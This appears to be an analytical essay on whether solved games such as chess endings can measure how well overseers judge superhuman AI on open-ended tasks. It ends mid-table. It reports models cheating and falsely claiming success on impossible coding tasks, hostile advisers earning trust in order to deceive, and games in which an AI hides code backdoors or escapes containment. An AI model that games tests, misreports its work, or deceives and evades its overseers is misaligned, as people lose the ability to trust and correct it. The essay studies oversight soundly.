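# Can solved games tell us how to oversee superhuman AI on open-ended tasks?

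## What a solved game measures, and what it would take for the measure to apply elsewhere

A solved game is one for which someone has worked out the result of perfect play by both sides. Noughts and crosses, for example, ends in a draw unless someone makes a mistake. Some solutions cover every position in the set being studied, so a computer can look up who is winning and which moves keep the win. Chess as a whole remains unsolved, but researchers have solved all positions with seven or fewer pieces this way, and even grandmasters make mistakes in some of those. Solved games interest people who study how humans could supervise artificial intelligence more capable than themselves, because the games provide problems above human ability along with the correct answers.

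Supervision gets hard when the overseer, who judges the work, is weaker than the adviser, who produces it. The overseer may be a person or an AI system that people already trust, and must accept or reject the adviser's recommendation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term scalable oversight for the process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. An overseer can judge work without redoing it, by asking for it in small pieces and checking those, or by listening to two advisers argue opposite sides. Testing whether such a method works requires comparing the overseer's verdicts with the truth, which in practice comes from labels, answers that competent people have marked as correct. Labels can be trusted only up to the human ceiling, the level of difficulty above which even the best human experts cannot reliably judge an answer. Above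 it, labels record only expert opinion, so scoring against them penalizes an adviser for being right where the experts are wrong and gives a perfect score to an oversight method that reproduces the experts' mistakes.

Training can make this worse. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so its remaining mistakes are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper examines the use of AI agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may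 disagree. Fuzziness alone is not a serious problem. People reliably sort pictures of buses, for example, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. The serious problem is what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed. Its example is nineteenth-century physicists' wide acceptance of a "luminiferous aether" as the medium of light without good evidence for it.

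A difficult chess ending fits this scheme awkwardly, because its criterion of success is very clear but humans still judge it badly. Anyone who uses solved games to learn about hard-to-supervise tasks is therefore relying on one shared feature, unreliable human judgement, and needs to argue that the lack of a clear criterion in those tasks makes no difference. That argument has to cover large differences when the tasks are open-ended, such as designing a study, changing a large program or recommending a policy. These tasks have no fixed list of possible answers and no value oracle, meaning a source that returns the true worth of an option on request.

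### Solving a game from the end

Counting-to-21 is small enough to solve by hand. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a total that starts at zero, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The game is a simple relative of Nim, in which players take matches from heaps. Engels and colleagues used Counting-to-21 as a preliminary test for language models.

The method is backward induction, which starts where the rules settle the result and works back to the start of the game. If the total is 17, 18, 19 or 20, the player to move says 21 and wins. If it is 16, the player to move must make it 17, 18, 19 or 20, and the opponent then says 21. Whoever says 16 can therefore win, so 16 can replace 21 as the target. A player who faces 12, 13, 14 or 15 can say 16, but a player who faces 11 must leave the opponent one of those four totals, and loses. The same reasoning shows that the player to move also loses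 at 6 and at 1.

| Total facing the player to move | Result for that player | Winning move | Turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 20 | win | say 21 | 1 |
| 16 | loss | none | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | win | say 16 | 3 |
| 11 | loss | none | 4 |
| 7 to 10 | win | say 11 | 5 |
| 6 | loss | none | 6 |
| 2 to 5 | win | say 6 | 7 |
| 1 | loss | none | 8 |
| 0 | win | say 1 | 9 |

The winning totals are therefore 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. They are five apart because when one player adds n, the other can always add 5 − n. The first player reaches these totals on turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the opponent can't change the result or the length of the game.

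*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) sets out the general procedure. Once all the possible successors of a position have values, the position gets the value of whichever successor is best for the player to move. This is repeated until every position has a value. The book's example is a race to 100 in steps of 1 to 10. Drawing out all the possibilities is infeasible, since the first four moves alone need 10,000 branches, but the same reasoning yields the winning totals 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. It follows as a theorem that in any finite two-player game where both players see everything and somebody must win, one player has a strategy that wins against any defence. If the rules allow draws, the third possibility is that each side can guarantee at least a draw. Nobody knows which of the three holds for chess from its starting position.

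Backward induction needs a ranking of the outcomes, which is easy to overlook in a game because the rules provide it. The same textbook gives the example of two business partners, Amy and Beth, who are dividing $100,000. Amy may offer an even split or 70–30 in her own favour. If Beth refuses, they go to court, and Beth can expect to come away with $20,000 after legal fees. If Beth cares only about money, she will accept the $30,000, so Amy does better to offer 70–30. If Beth would rather lose $10,000 than accept an unfair deal, she will refuse, and Amy does better to offer the even split. The tree of moves is the same in both cases, but the solution depends on how Beth ranks the outcomes. The rules of chess rank a win above a draw, whereas the parties to a policy dispute may disagree about the ranking itself.

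### Tablebases and engines

A chess tablebase stores the exact result of every position with up to a fixed number of pieces. Its builders compute these results by retrograde analysis, which works backward from finished games one turn at a time. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes the method using two kinds of sets. Let W(i) be the positions in which the player to move can force a win within i turns, and L(i) those in which the player to move will lose within i turns. The positions where the game has already ended give W(0) and L(0). A position then joins W(i+1) if at least one move from it leads into L(i), and joins L(i+1) if every move from it leads into W(i).

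In Counting-to-21 the running total only goes up, but in chess a king can step out and back, so positions can repeat and there may be no point at which all of a position's successors have values. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes how to handle this. The program can call a position won once it finds one successor that is lost for the opponent, and can ignore the others. For each position still open, it counts the successors it has yet to process. When it finds no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws.

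*Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that a database of this kind contains the exact minimax value, the result when both sides play their best, calculated without rules of thumb. The correct moves can look artificial and counterintuitive. The value is exact only for a given set of rules. Some forced wins take so long that a tournament player could first claim a draw under the rule about fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the builders of a table must decide which result to store.

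An engine differs from a tablebase, although people often confuse the two. It searches ahead as far as time allows and then estimates the value of the positions it reaches. These estimates are good enough to beat any human, but they are not guaranteed to be correct. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) explain in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* why this rules engines out as an answer key. An engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result under best play, so any rule for deciding whether the lower-scoring move is a mistake would mix the human's errors with the engine's peculiarities. With a tablebase, a move is an error if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. (No move in a lost position can be an error.) This definition is clear but coarse, because it treats two moves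 that both hold the draw as equal even if one of them sets the opponent a much harder problem.

Programmers combine endgame databases, which make a program's play perfect near the end of the game, with strong but fallible estimates of earlier positions. IBM's chess program Deep Blue used a database of five-piece and some six-piece endings, and the checkers champion Chinook owed much of its strength to an eight-piece database, according to *Learning to Play*.

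### Putting a number on difficulty

Once the values exist, a researcher can add a difficulty scale, a rule that assigns each problem a number for how hard it is. Researchers have proposed several such scales.

- **Distance to a forced result.** This is the right-hand column of the table above, and in chess usually the number of moves to checkmate. Some tablebases count instead to the next decisive capture or promotion, and the two counts can favour different moves.
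- **Share of legal moves that are errors.** Anderson and colleagues call this the blunder potential. It equals the chance that someone who picked a move at random would go wrong.
- **Search effort.** How far ahead, or through how many positions, must a player look before the right move shows itself? Anderson and colleagues used a two-move version, on the reasoning that a bad move is harder to recognise as bad when most of the opponent's replies would fail to punish it. Looking deeper than that did not improve their predictions of human mistakes.
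- **Observed human error rate.** Take a position that many people have faced and count how many erred, with a tablebase to mark the answers. The number depends on who was playing and how fast; the amateur games in that study gave each side three minutes.

The scales can disagree widely, as Counting-to-21 shows. At totals of both zero and 17, a player has four moves, and three of them are errors. The two positions are therefore equally hard by share of errors, at 75 percent, but 17 is one turn from the end and zero is nine turns away. Anyone who can add will find the winning move at 17, while at zero most newcomers would presumably have to guess.

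### Three questions to ask of a study

Whether a scale measures difficulty at all is a question of construct validity, which is part of a scheme that the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell published in 2002. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the scheme to trials in which people work with AI. A hypothetical experiment helps distinguish the scheme's parts. Two hundred club players receive advice on chess endings, some of it bad. Half of them also hear a debate between two engines about each recommendation, and that half accepts fewer bad moves.

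Suppose chess players judge advice on solved endings, and the half who also read an argument between two AI systems judge it better. The study has internal validity if the argument caused the improvement, rather than stronger players happening to land in that half. A solved game helps greatly with this, since nobody can dispute which advice was bad. Construct validity is the extent to which a study measures what it claims to measure. If the experimenters report that the argument helped most on hard positions, but count a position as hard when it is far from checkmate, that claim could be wrong even in a flawless experiment, because distance may be a poor stand-in for difficulty. External validity is the extent to which a finding holds in another setting, population or task, such as a civil servant using an argument between AI systems to spot a bad recommendation on housing. Here a solved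 game is at a disadvantage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists short artificial tasks that do not reflect real work among the standard threats to external validity, and a chess ending with six pieces is such a task.

Statisticians divide external validity further into generalizability and transportability. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) uses the first term when the people in a study form part of the population the researcher cares about, and the second when that population lies at least partly outside the study. Chess positions are not even a biased sample of research problems, so applying results from chess to research is a matter of transportability, the more demanding of the two. Degtiar and Rose also note that a study and its target can differ in their subjects, setting, treatment and way of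 measuring outcomes. Most available methods deal with differences in subjects and assume that the other three cause no trouble. A move from chess endings to policy advice could easily change all four.

### The reweighting formula

The best-known tool for transport comes from causal inference. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, researchers can estimate its average effect in New York without a second trial. They multiply the Los Angeles effect at each age by that age group's share of New York's population, then add up the results. Demographers have used the same method, which they call standardisation, for about a century.

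To apply this to oversight, put difficulty in the place of age and the overseer's mistakes in the place of the medical outcome. Write d for a level of difficulty:

target error rate = sum over all d of [ P(error given d) × share of d in the target ]

The first factor comes from the game and the second from the work one wants to oversee. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose an overseer wrongly accepts or rejects advice 5 percent of the time on easy problems, 20 percent on medium ones and 45 percent on hard ones.

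| Difficulty level (invented figures) | Error rate at that level | Share in the game | Share in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 45% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | | 17.5% | 33.5% |

The overall error rate is 2.5 + 6 + 9 = 17.5 percent in the game and 0.5 + 6 + 27 = 33.5 percent in the target. The rate nearly doubles because the overseer meets more hard problems, even though she is no worse at any level of difficulty. People who build AI benchmarks face the same problem when they report a plain average over tasks that users send in quite different proportions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that they also publish, where possible, a score weighted to the mix of tasks in actual use.

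Solved games are useful because the formula needs an error rate for every level that occurs in the target, a condition that Degtiar and Rose call positivity of selection. Ordinary labelled data stop at the human ceiling, so a table built from them would have no error rate in its bottom row, and for superhuman AI that row may get most of the weight in the formula. A solved game can supply the missing error rate.

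The measure from a solved game can apply elsewhere only under two assumptions, which are worth stating explicitly. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers readily list the threats to transferring a result, because doing so looks prudent, but are much more reluctant to state the assumptions that would justify the transfer, because every explicit assumption invites criticism.

The first is that someone can measure d in the target. In chess, the solution includes a table of distances to mate, but a research plan has no such table. Computing the share of options that are errors requires a list of the options and an oracle to mark them, and computing a human error rate requires knowing who erred. Search effort is easier to record, as hours spent on a problem, but if nobody has got the problem right, those hours do not show how many it needed. Assuming a plausible spread of difficulty does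 not help either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues similarly that, in open-ended conversations with language models, writing down a probability distribution over future inputs does not establish that the inputs will follow it.

The second, more demanding assumption is that the error rate at each level of difficulty stays the same when the task changes. Reweighting corrects for a different mix of problems, but not for a different relationship between difficulty and error. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can go wrong even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age. If people in New York acquire the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal scores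 will tend to differ in age, and therefore in how they respond to the same drug. Reweighting by proficiency then gives a wrong answer, and researchers can't detect the error from the recorded data.

Distance to mate could well be a proxy of this sort. Suppose, again with invented figures, that overseers make mistakes on hard problems only when they must keep many variations in mind at once, and that they then fail half the time. In the game, 90 percent of the hard problems require this, which gives the 45 percent error rate in the table. In the target, only half of them do, because a researcher can write things down and return to them the next day. The true error rate on hard problems there is 25 percent, and the overall rate is 21.5 percent, compared with the 33.5 percent the formula gave. The formula could as easily underestimate the error rate, which is the more dangerous mistake for an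 overseer, if the hard problems in the target had a further source of confusion that chess lacks, such as a disputed goal.

We can't adjust for "being a game" the way we adjust for age. According to Degtiar and Rose, the adjustment cannot use a variable that completely separates the study from the target. For example, if every trial took place in a teaching hospital and the patients of interest all attend community clinics, we can't adjust for the type of hospital, because the trials include no community clinic patients to compare with.

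The second assumption therefore rests on judgement. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes its medical counterpart as often strong and untestable, something to assess from knowledge of the subject. A doctor who doubts it may be able to run a second trial in New York, but for a task above the human ceiling, nobody could mark the answers from a second trial. Bowkis and colleagues see the same obstacle in training AI systems, since no one can directly measure how well a skill has carried over to the true task if no one can evaluate performance on it. An argument for transfer therefore has to explain what causes overseers to go wrong at a given level of difficulty in a game, and give reasons to expect the same causes at work when they read a research plan or a policy memo.

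## The case that solved games are evidence about oversight

People who think solved games can tell us about oversight do have an account of why overseers go wrong. The argument runs as follows.

1. Solved games contain problems above the human ceiling, together with an exact record of which answers are right.
2. When people judge such problems, their errors rise with difficulty in a regular way.
3. Part of that regularity comes from the people who judge, and would remain if they were judging something other than chess.
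4. We can therefore expect that part to appear in other work, including work that nobody can mark.

Tablebases settle the first claim. The claims about regular errors and their causes are empirical, and most of the evidence comes from chess endings. The conclusion also depends on an easily missed assumption, that overseers elsewhere are the same sort of judge as the chess players.

### How people go wrong in solved endings

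Anderson and colleagues used about 200 million games between amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept the positions with six or fewer pieces in which the player to move could still win or draw, and checked each move against a tablebase. This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by the tournament players. They knew each player's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength in which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. For the amateurs, they also knew how much time was left on the clock.

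Error rates climbed steadily with blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are errors. A simple model fits the curve fairly well. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given bad one, and write β for the blunder potential. Then

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The same formula covers both weak and strong players, with only the constant c changed. The best fit is a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. Where half the legal moves are errors, the formula gives error rates of about 6 percent for the amateurs and 1 percent for the tournament players. Where nine moves in ten are errors, the rates are about 38 percent and 8 percent.

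The difficulty of a position affected error rates much more than the player's skill did. Amateurs rated 1800 can expect to score about 97 percent against amateurs rated 1200, yet they made more errors than the lower-rated group when their positions had a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Difficulty also mattered more than time. Among players of similar rating, those with 8 to 12 seconds left erred less often than those who had over a minute left but faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher.

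Anderson and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether an amateur would err, using a sample in which half the decisions were errors.

| Information available to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| All three | 75% |

I wouldn't read this table as a general rule about skill and difficulty, though. How much a factor helps prediction depends on how much it varies in the sample, and chess endings range from trivial to very hard. When the researchers held the position fixed, using 25 very common positions, prediction from the player's rating alone reached 62 percent. In an office where every case was about equally hard, the reviewer's skill could well matter most.

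In a few common positions, stronger players erred more often than weaker ones. Deliberate risk-taking does not seem to explain this, because in the examples the researchers give, the player to move has a forced win and can do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gains nothing. If something similar happens in other work, giving a problem to the most experienced reviewer would help on average but do harm on some kinds of problem, and without an answer key nobody would find out which kinds.

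These players all chose their own moves, whereas an overseer judges someone else's recommendation. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, tested something closer to the overseer's job. They showed 3,966 online chess players up to 25 endgame positions each, with one legal move highlighted, and asked whether that move would win, draw or lose. Players had between 5 and 45 seconds to answer. The three kinds of move were equally likely, so guessing would have been wrong two times in three. The players were wrong 37 percent of the time.

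For winning and losing moves, the error rate rose almost linearly with the distance to checkmate, by about 0.6 percentage points per move. A win that takes 40 more moves to force should therefore receive about 25 more wrong verdicts per hundred. This trend holds on average, but distance to checkmate is a poor predictor of any single verdict because it accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in individual verdicts.

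The two studies show that errors rise with difficulty in a regular way, but they give limited evidence about problems above the human ceiling. Salant and Spenkuch left out moves more than 50 moves from mate, which are roughly the hardest 5 percent. In the formula that fits the tournament players, the error rate reaches one half only when 99 percent of legal moves are errors, and a position with few pieces seldom has close to a hundred legal moves. Individual endings can be much harder than this average suggests. Still, the curves are based mostly on problems that strong players usually get right, so applying them above the ceiling means extrapolating even within chess. Researchers could fill this gap by testing experts on the hardest positions in the tablebases.

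### Which patterns belong to the players

One way to tell whether a pattern comes from chess or from the players is to keep the positions and change the players. If it comes from chess, it should still appear.

Some of what Anderson and colleagues found clearly comes from chess. Random moves would also go wrong more often as blunder potential rose, so part of the rise in errors is arithmetic. The rules of chess and the way games develop also explain why so many endings in the data have either exactly one bad move or exactly one good one. The players determine how far their error rate stays below the random rate, and how that gap changes with skill. Human habits presumably also explain which positions trip up stronger players, and why players who spent longer on a move erred more often. The latter finding suggests that they took the time because they didn't know what to do.

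McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, changed the player directly. They asked whether a weakened engine plays like a weaker human. Limiting how far ahead the engine Stockfish could search did make it weaker, but the weakened versions matched human moves only 33 to 41 percent of the time, and all of them matched strong humans better than weak ones. The researchers then trained a neural network called Maia on human games, with a separate version for each level of skill. Maia matched between 46 and 53 percent of human moves, and each version did best on players at or near the level of its training games. It was also the best of the programs at predicting moves that were serious mistakes. (Stockfish decided which moves were mistakes, so that last result lacks the certainty of a tablebase. Matching moves needs no answer key.)

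Two players of similar strength can therefore make different kinds of mistakes. This supports the claim that some error patterns depend on the judge. It also limits the conclusion, because many plans for scalable oversight use AI overseers, which may not make the same mistakes as humans. A curve measured on human chess players might not hold for an AI judge assessing the same endings.

Another human pattern may be that people stop searching once they find a move that seems good enough. Salant and Spenkuch examined about 227 million endgame decisions from the chess site Lichess, in positions where the player had at least one winning move. When one winning move was harder to evaluate, players chose the other winning moves more often. That is what we'd expect if players take the first move that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, because they would pass over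 the hard move and settle on another. If they instead evaluated several moves and picked the one that looked best, they should have chosen the other winning moves less often, because their estimates of the hard move would scatter more widely and it would more often look better than the others by accident.

The result held in both slow and fast games. For more than 80 percent of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand recorded decisions, the data ruled out the hypothesis that they pick the best-looking move. An overseer who satisfices would approve the first research plan that looks acceptable without comparing it with the alternatives, and this habit does not seem specific to chess.

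Salant and Spenkuch also suggest a cause of error that could apply outside chess. People may break a large object into parts, estimate the value of each part and add up the results. If there are k parts and each estimate has an independent error of typical size s, the total has a typical error of s√k. The typical error in valuing a contract would then double if it had four times as many clauses. They cite a laboratory experiment on health insurance in which people chose an inferior plan more often when it had more contingencies.

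I think this is the best support the argument has, because it offers a reason why errors should grow in other work and one case in which they did. The mechanism suits contracts better than chess, because the value of a chess move is not a sum, and a single overlooked reply can turn a win into a draw. Salant and Spenkuch recommend validating any measure of complexity by experiment in each new application, and they have validated theirs only for chess. We can reasonably expect larger objects to be harder to judge elsewhere, but the figure of 0.6 points per move describes only online chess players with less than a minute to answer.

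### Chess advisers of unknown loyalty

In the examples so far, the problems have been difficult, but nobody has been trying to make the judge fail. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed using chess to study an overseer who cannot tell whose side the adviser is on, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). They were thinking of a future AI system that people allow only to answer questions, because they fear what else it might do.

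In their set-up, a player receives advice from a program far stronger than either player. The program is randomly assigned to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of each assignment but not which one was made, and a hostile adviser is likely enough that always ignoring the advice beats always following it. The question is whether the player can do better than either of these strategies.

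At first all the participants (the player, a friendly adviser, a hostile adviser and an opponent) would be AI systems, so that they could learn from millions of games. The researchers would train the opponent separately, with no indication that advisers exist. They would adjust computing power until the player and opponent were equally strong without advice, so that any later advantage would have to come from the advice. On each turn, the player would commit to a move before hearing from the adviser. It could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so the researchers could see exactly when advice changed a decision.

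The experiment would mainly measure how likely a friendly adviser must be before the player starts to listen. Miller and colleagues argue that a threshold of 40 percent would be worse news for handling a powerful AI system than one of 20 percent, because a lower threshold means that players can get something useful from a less trustworthy source. It would be worse still if the best policy were never to listen. If the best players followed only advice they could understand, that would suggest that comprehensibility is the key to using such systems safely. The experimenters could also vary the length of the messages and allow questions, to see how much each helps.

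A low threshold for following advice can mislead, though. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which. A guess succeeds one time in ten, so the player should follow the advice whenever the chance of a friendly adviser exceeds 10 percent, even if the player has learned nothing about judging advice. A chess player in a hopeless position likewise has little to lose by following advice. Miller and colleagues would therefore track the player's estimated chance of winning, to tell whether the player is judging the advice well or following it out of desperation.

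Another of their door games shows when good advice can prove good intentions. One door hides a large prize, another a small one, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and the adviser suggests one before each choice. A friendly adviser names the large prize first. A hostile adviser won't, because no later trick could make up for giving it away, so a player who finds the large prize can trust the next suggestion. This changes if another door hides a trap that springs only if opened second and does more harm than the large prize does good. A hostile adviser will then give up the large prize to earn trust for the second suggestion, so good advice in the first round no longer proves good intentions. Economists call the first outcome a separating equilibrium and the second a pooling equilibrium.

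The lesson about the trap should hold wherever the payoffs have that structure, whether the choice involves doors or medical advice. But it follows from reasoning about incentives, so chess data can't make it more secure. Chess data would be needed to establish the thresholds, which may not transfer to other tasks.

Miller and colleagues write that there would be reason to suspect that findings about handling advisers apply to a powerful AI system only if the same findings recurred across many kinds of games and situations, including games with chance, hidden information, more than two players or partly overlapping interests. If the findings differed from game to game, researchers could try to learn which circumstances make an untrustworthy adviser manageable, and use powerful systems only in those. Miller and colleagues also worry that developers who outwit a chess adviser could wrongly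 conclude that they can handle a much more capable system. Their paper is a proposal without results, although researchers have since tried deceptive chess advisers on human players.

### From Counting-to-21 to four oversight games

Engels and colleagues made the closest published use of the inference when they checked a curve on a solved game and then applied it to games about oversight. The curve relates a language model's general ability to its skill at a particular game. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and skill at each game with a separate Elo rating computed from wins and losses in that game.

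They expected three phases. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model cannot play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above g₁, skill rises in a straight line. Above a second level, g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, so further ability is wasted. If g is general ability and E is skill at the game,

E(g) = E₁ + α × [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The formula therefore starts at a floor of E₁, rises with slope α, and then levels off at a ceiling. It is called a Double ReLU.

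To test for this three-phase shape, the researchers described Counting-to-21 to various language models, asked each to write a program that plays it, and ran the programs against one another. The ratings showed all three phases, though the pattern was somewhat irregular among the weaker models. The game is solved, so it was clear that the ratings hit a ceiling because the best models had found the winning strategy and could not improve on it.

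The researchers used Counting-to-21 to see all three phases at once. This use of a solved game is more modest than the one described in the numbered argument, because nobody checked individual moves against the solution and the game is far below the limit of human ability.

They then turned to four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, faces an adversary, called the Houdini. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the player secretly working against them. In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and a judge without access to the source material picks a side. In Backdoor Code, one model tries to hide a flaw in a program that another inspects. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another tries to contain it, and a third narrates events and decides who won.

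Each model received one rating as overseer and one as adversary. The overseer's chance of winning follows from the difference between the two sides' ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

The researchers wanted to know how well a trusted model could oversee one with much greater general ability. They allowed oversight in steps, where the trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities of success at each step.

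To illustrate the trade-off with an invented example, suppose the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able adversary. In a single step, the advantage and the gap cancel out, so the overseer wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the probability of winning is 0.76 for each step and 0.58 for both. With three equal steps, it rises to 0.82 for each step but falls to 0.56 for all three, so two steps are best in this example.

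The fitted curves gave these estimates for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Adversary's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, more steeply | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slightly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
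| Wargames | rises | roughly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. All four figures also lie outside the range of the data. The models, which date from early 2025 or before, had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two of them were even 300 points apart. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue without reaching a ceiling. They also treat the steps as independent, although the experiments covered only single steps and the researchers acknowledge that errors might compound from one step to the next.

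Counting-to-21 supported the shape of the curve behind these numbers, but the slopes and starting levels had to come from new experiments in each game. The slopes and levels differed a great deal, as Engels and colleagues say. Debate and Wargames have similar slopes, yet the estimates are 51.7 percent for Debate and 9.4 percent for Wargames, so knowing the slopes without the starting levels would have been little help. Even within Debate, judges improved with general ability on three of the four question sets but hardly improved on the fourth.

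The oversight games tested the curve's shape less strictly than Counting-to-21 did. For each set of ratings, the researchers compared a straight line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling and the full curve, and kept whichever best balanced accuracy against the number of parameters. This is a sensible way to choose a curve, but such a flexible family will fit almost any data in which ability either helps or makes no difference, so its success in four further games does not add much support for the shape.

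Flat stretches are also hard to interpret. The debaters' ratings barely changed with general ability, and the formula allows three explanations: ability may make no difference to a debater, the models may all have reached the ceiling, or they may all still be below the level at which ability starts to help. In the last case, stronger debaters could begin to outpace the judge. Engels and colleagues take the flat line as a promising sign for oversight, and they may be right, but Debate, unlike Counting-to-21, has no known solution to check this against.

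The steep slope in Backdoor Code mostly reflects programming ability, so it can't be used to forecast how fast deception improves. Stronger adversaries won more often because they more often produced a program that met the rules of the game. Among programs that qualified, overseers caught the flaws of strong and weak models about equally often.

Defenders of the inference can reply that a shared shape is useful even if every number has to be measured again. In their summary of the work, Engels and colleagues advise practitioners to assume that skill rises in a straight line with general ability, measure the slopes for both sides, and work out the best number of steps. That is far less work than mapping an unknown curve. Designers can also aim for oversight arrangements in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from each increase in ability. The chess data fit this reply well, since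 Anderson and colleagues described amateurs and tournament players with one formula and two values of c.

I think the reply succeeds for tasks where someone can run the new measurements. Each of the four games had a way to decide who won: the rules of Mafia, an answer key for the debate questions, test cases for the code, and the narrator's verdict in Wargames. If we could score verdicts on research plans, we could fit a slope for that task too, at least over the range of models available. Beyond that range, we would have to rely on the shape of the curve alone, and the evidence for that shape there comes from one small game in which the best models had already reached perfect play.

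## The case that the measure cannot be carried over

Sceptics are most concerned with tasks on which nobody can run new measurements. Researchers turned to chess because they had no way to mark verdicts on research plans, and for the same reason they can't check that a result from chess holds for research plans. On this view, the transfer can be checked only on tasks where chess is little needed.

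### The true task and its proxy

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe this problem in training AI agents to do alignment research. They distinguish the true task, which people want the agent to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A game used to study oversight relates to real work as the proxy does to the true task, though they don't discuss solved games.

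Skill at predicting test results may not carry over to designing experiments. Both tasks involve predicting how models behave, which is a reason to expect carry-over, and an agent that predicts test results well may have learned what drives the behaviour. But it has learned this only for the situations in the tests. If a dishonest model can pass them, an agent could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss the dishonesty. Similarly, an overseer might learn to catch bad chess moves by always looking for the opponent's most forcing reply, but that habit would be little help in judging whether a survey had asked the right people.

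Bowkis and colleagues break the case for transfer into three claims. Applied to an AI overseer that learns to judge chess advice and must then judge research plans, they are:

1. Overseers that judge chess advice well also judge research plans well.
2. This link between the two skills survives the move from training to real use.
3. The overseer's level of performance survives the move too.

They worry less about whether the link and the performance hold up after the move, because developers have promising techniques for this, such as continuing to train a system on data from its use. This would work better for chess than for research plans, since someone has to grade the new data. They worry more about whether the link exists at all. A laboratory could look for it among research plans that people can judge, and might find it. But those plans are not a random sample of research plans, and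 the laboratory needs to know whether the link also exists among the plans people can't judge.

Some people expect that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also produce good judgement on tasks that nobody can check. They can point out that language models write well even though good writing has no clear criterion. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Readers can tell good prose from bad, so developers can train models on readers' verdicts, and this explains the success without transfer from checkable tasks. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to withhold that feedback and see whether the writing still improved.

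Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of models' misbehaviour in early 2026 to poor incentives in how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. Bowkis and colleagues add that misbehaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of attempts. An overseer who had practised only on advisers that try their best and sometimes fail would be unprepared for this.

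Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways around this problem. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict, without testing, how a skill learned on a proxy will carry over to the true task. Or they could get better at evaluating the true task, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can judge, and use those evaluations to validate the proxy. Even with such evaluations available, Bowkis and colleagues note, training on a proxy and checking the result may take fewer resources than training on the evaluations directly. A solved game could be useful for the same reason, since it can supply millions of verdicts with little effort, while a panel of specialists might manage a few dozen careful ones.

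### Four tasks compared

The sceptics' case becomes more concrete if we ask what would play the part of each element of a solved game in open-ended work.

| Task | Position | Legal moves | End of the game | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
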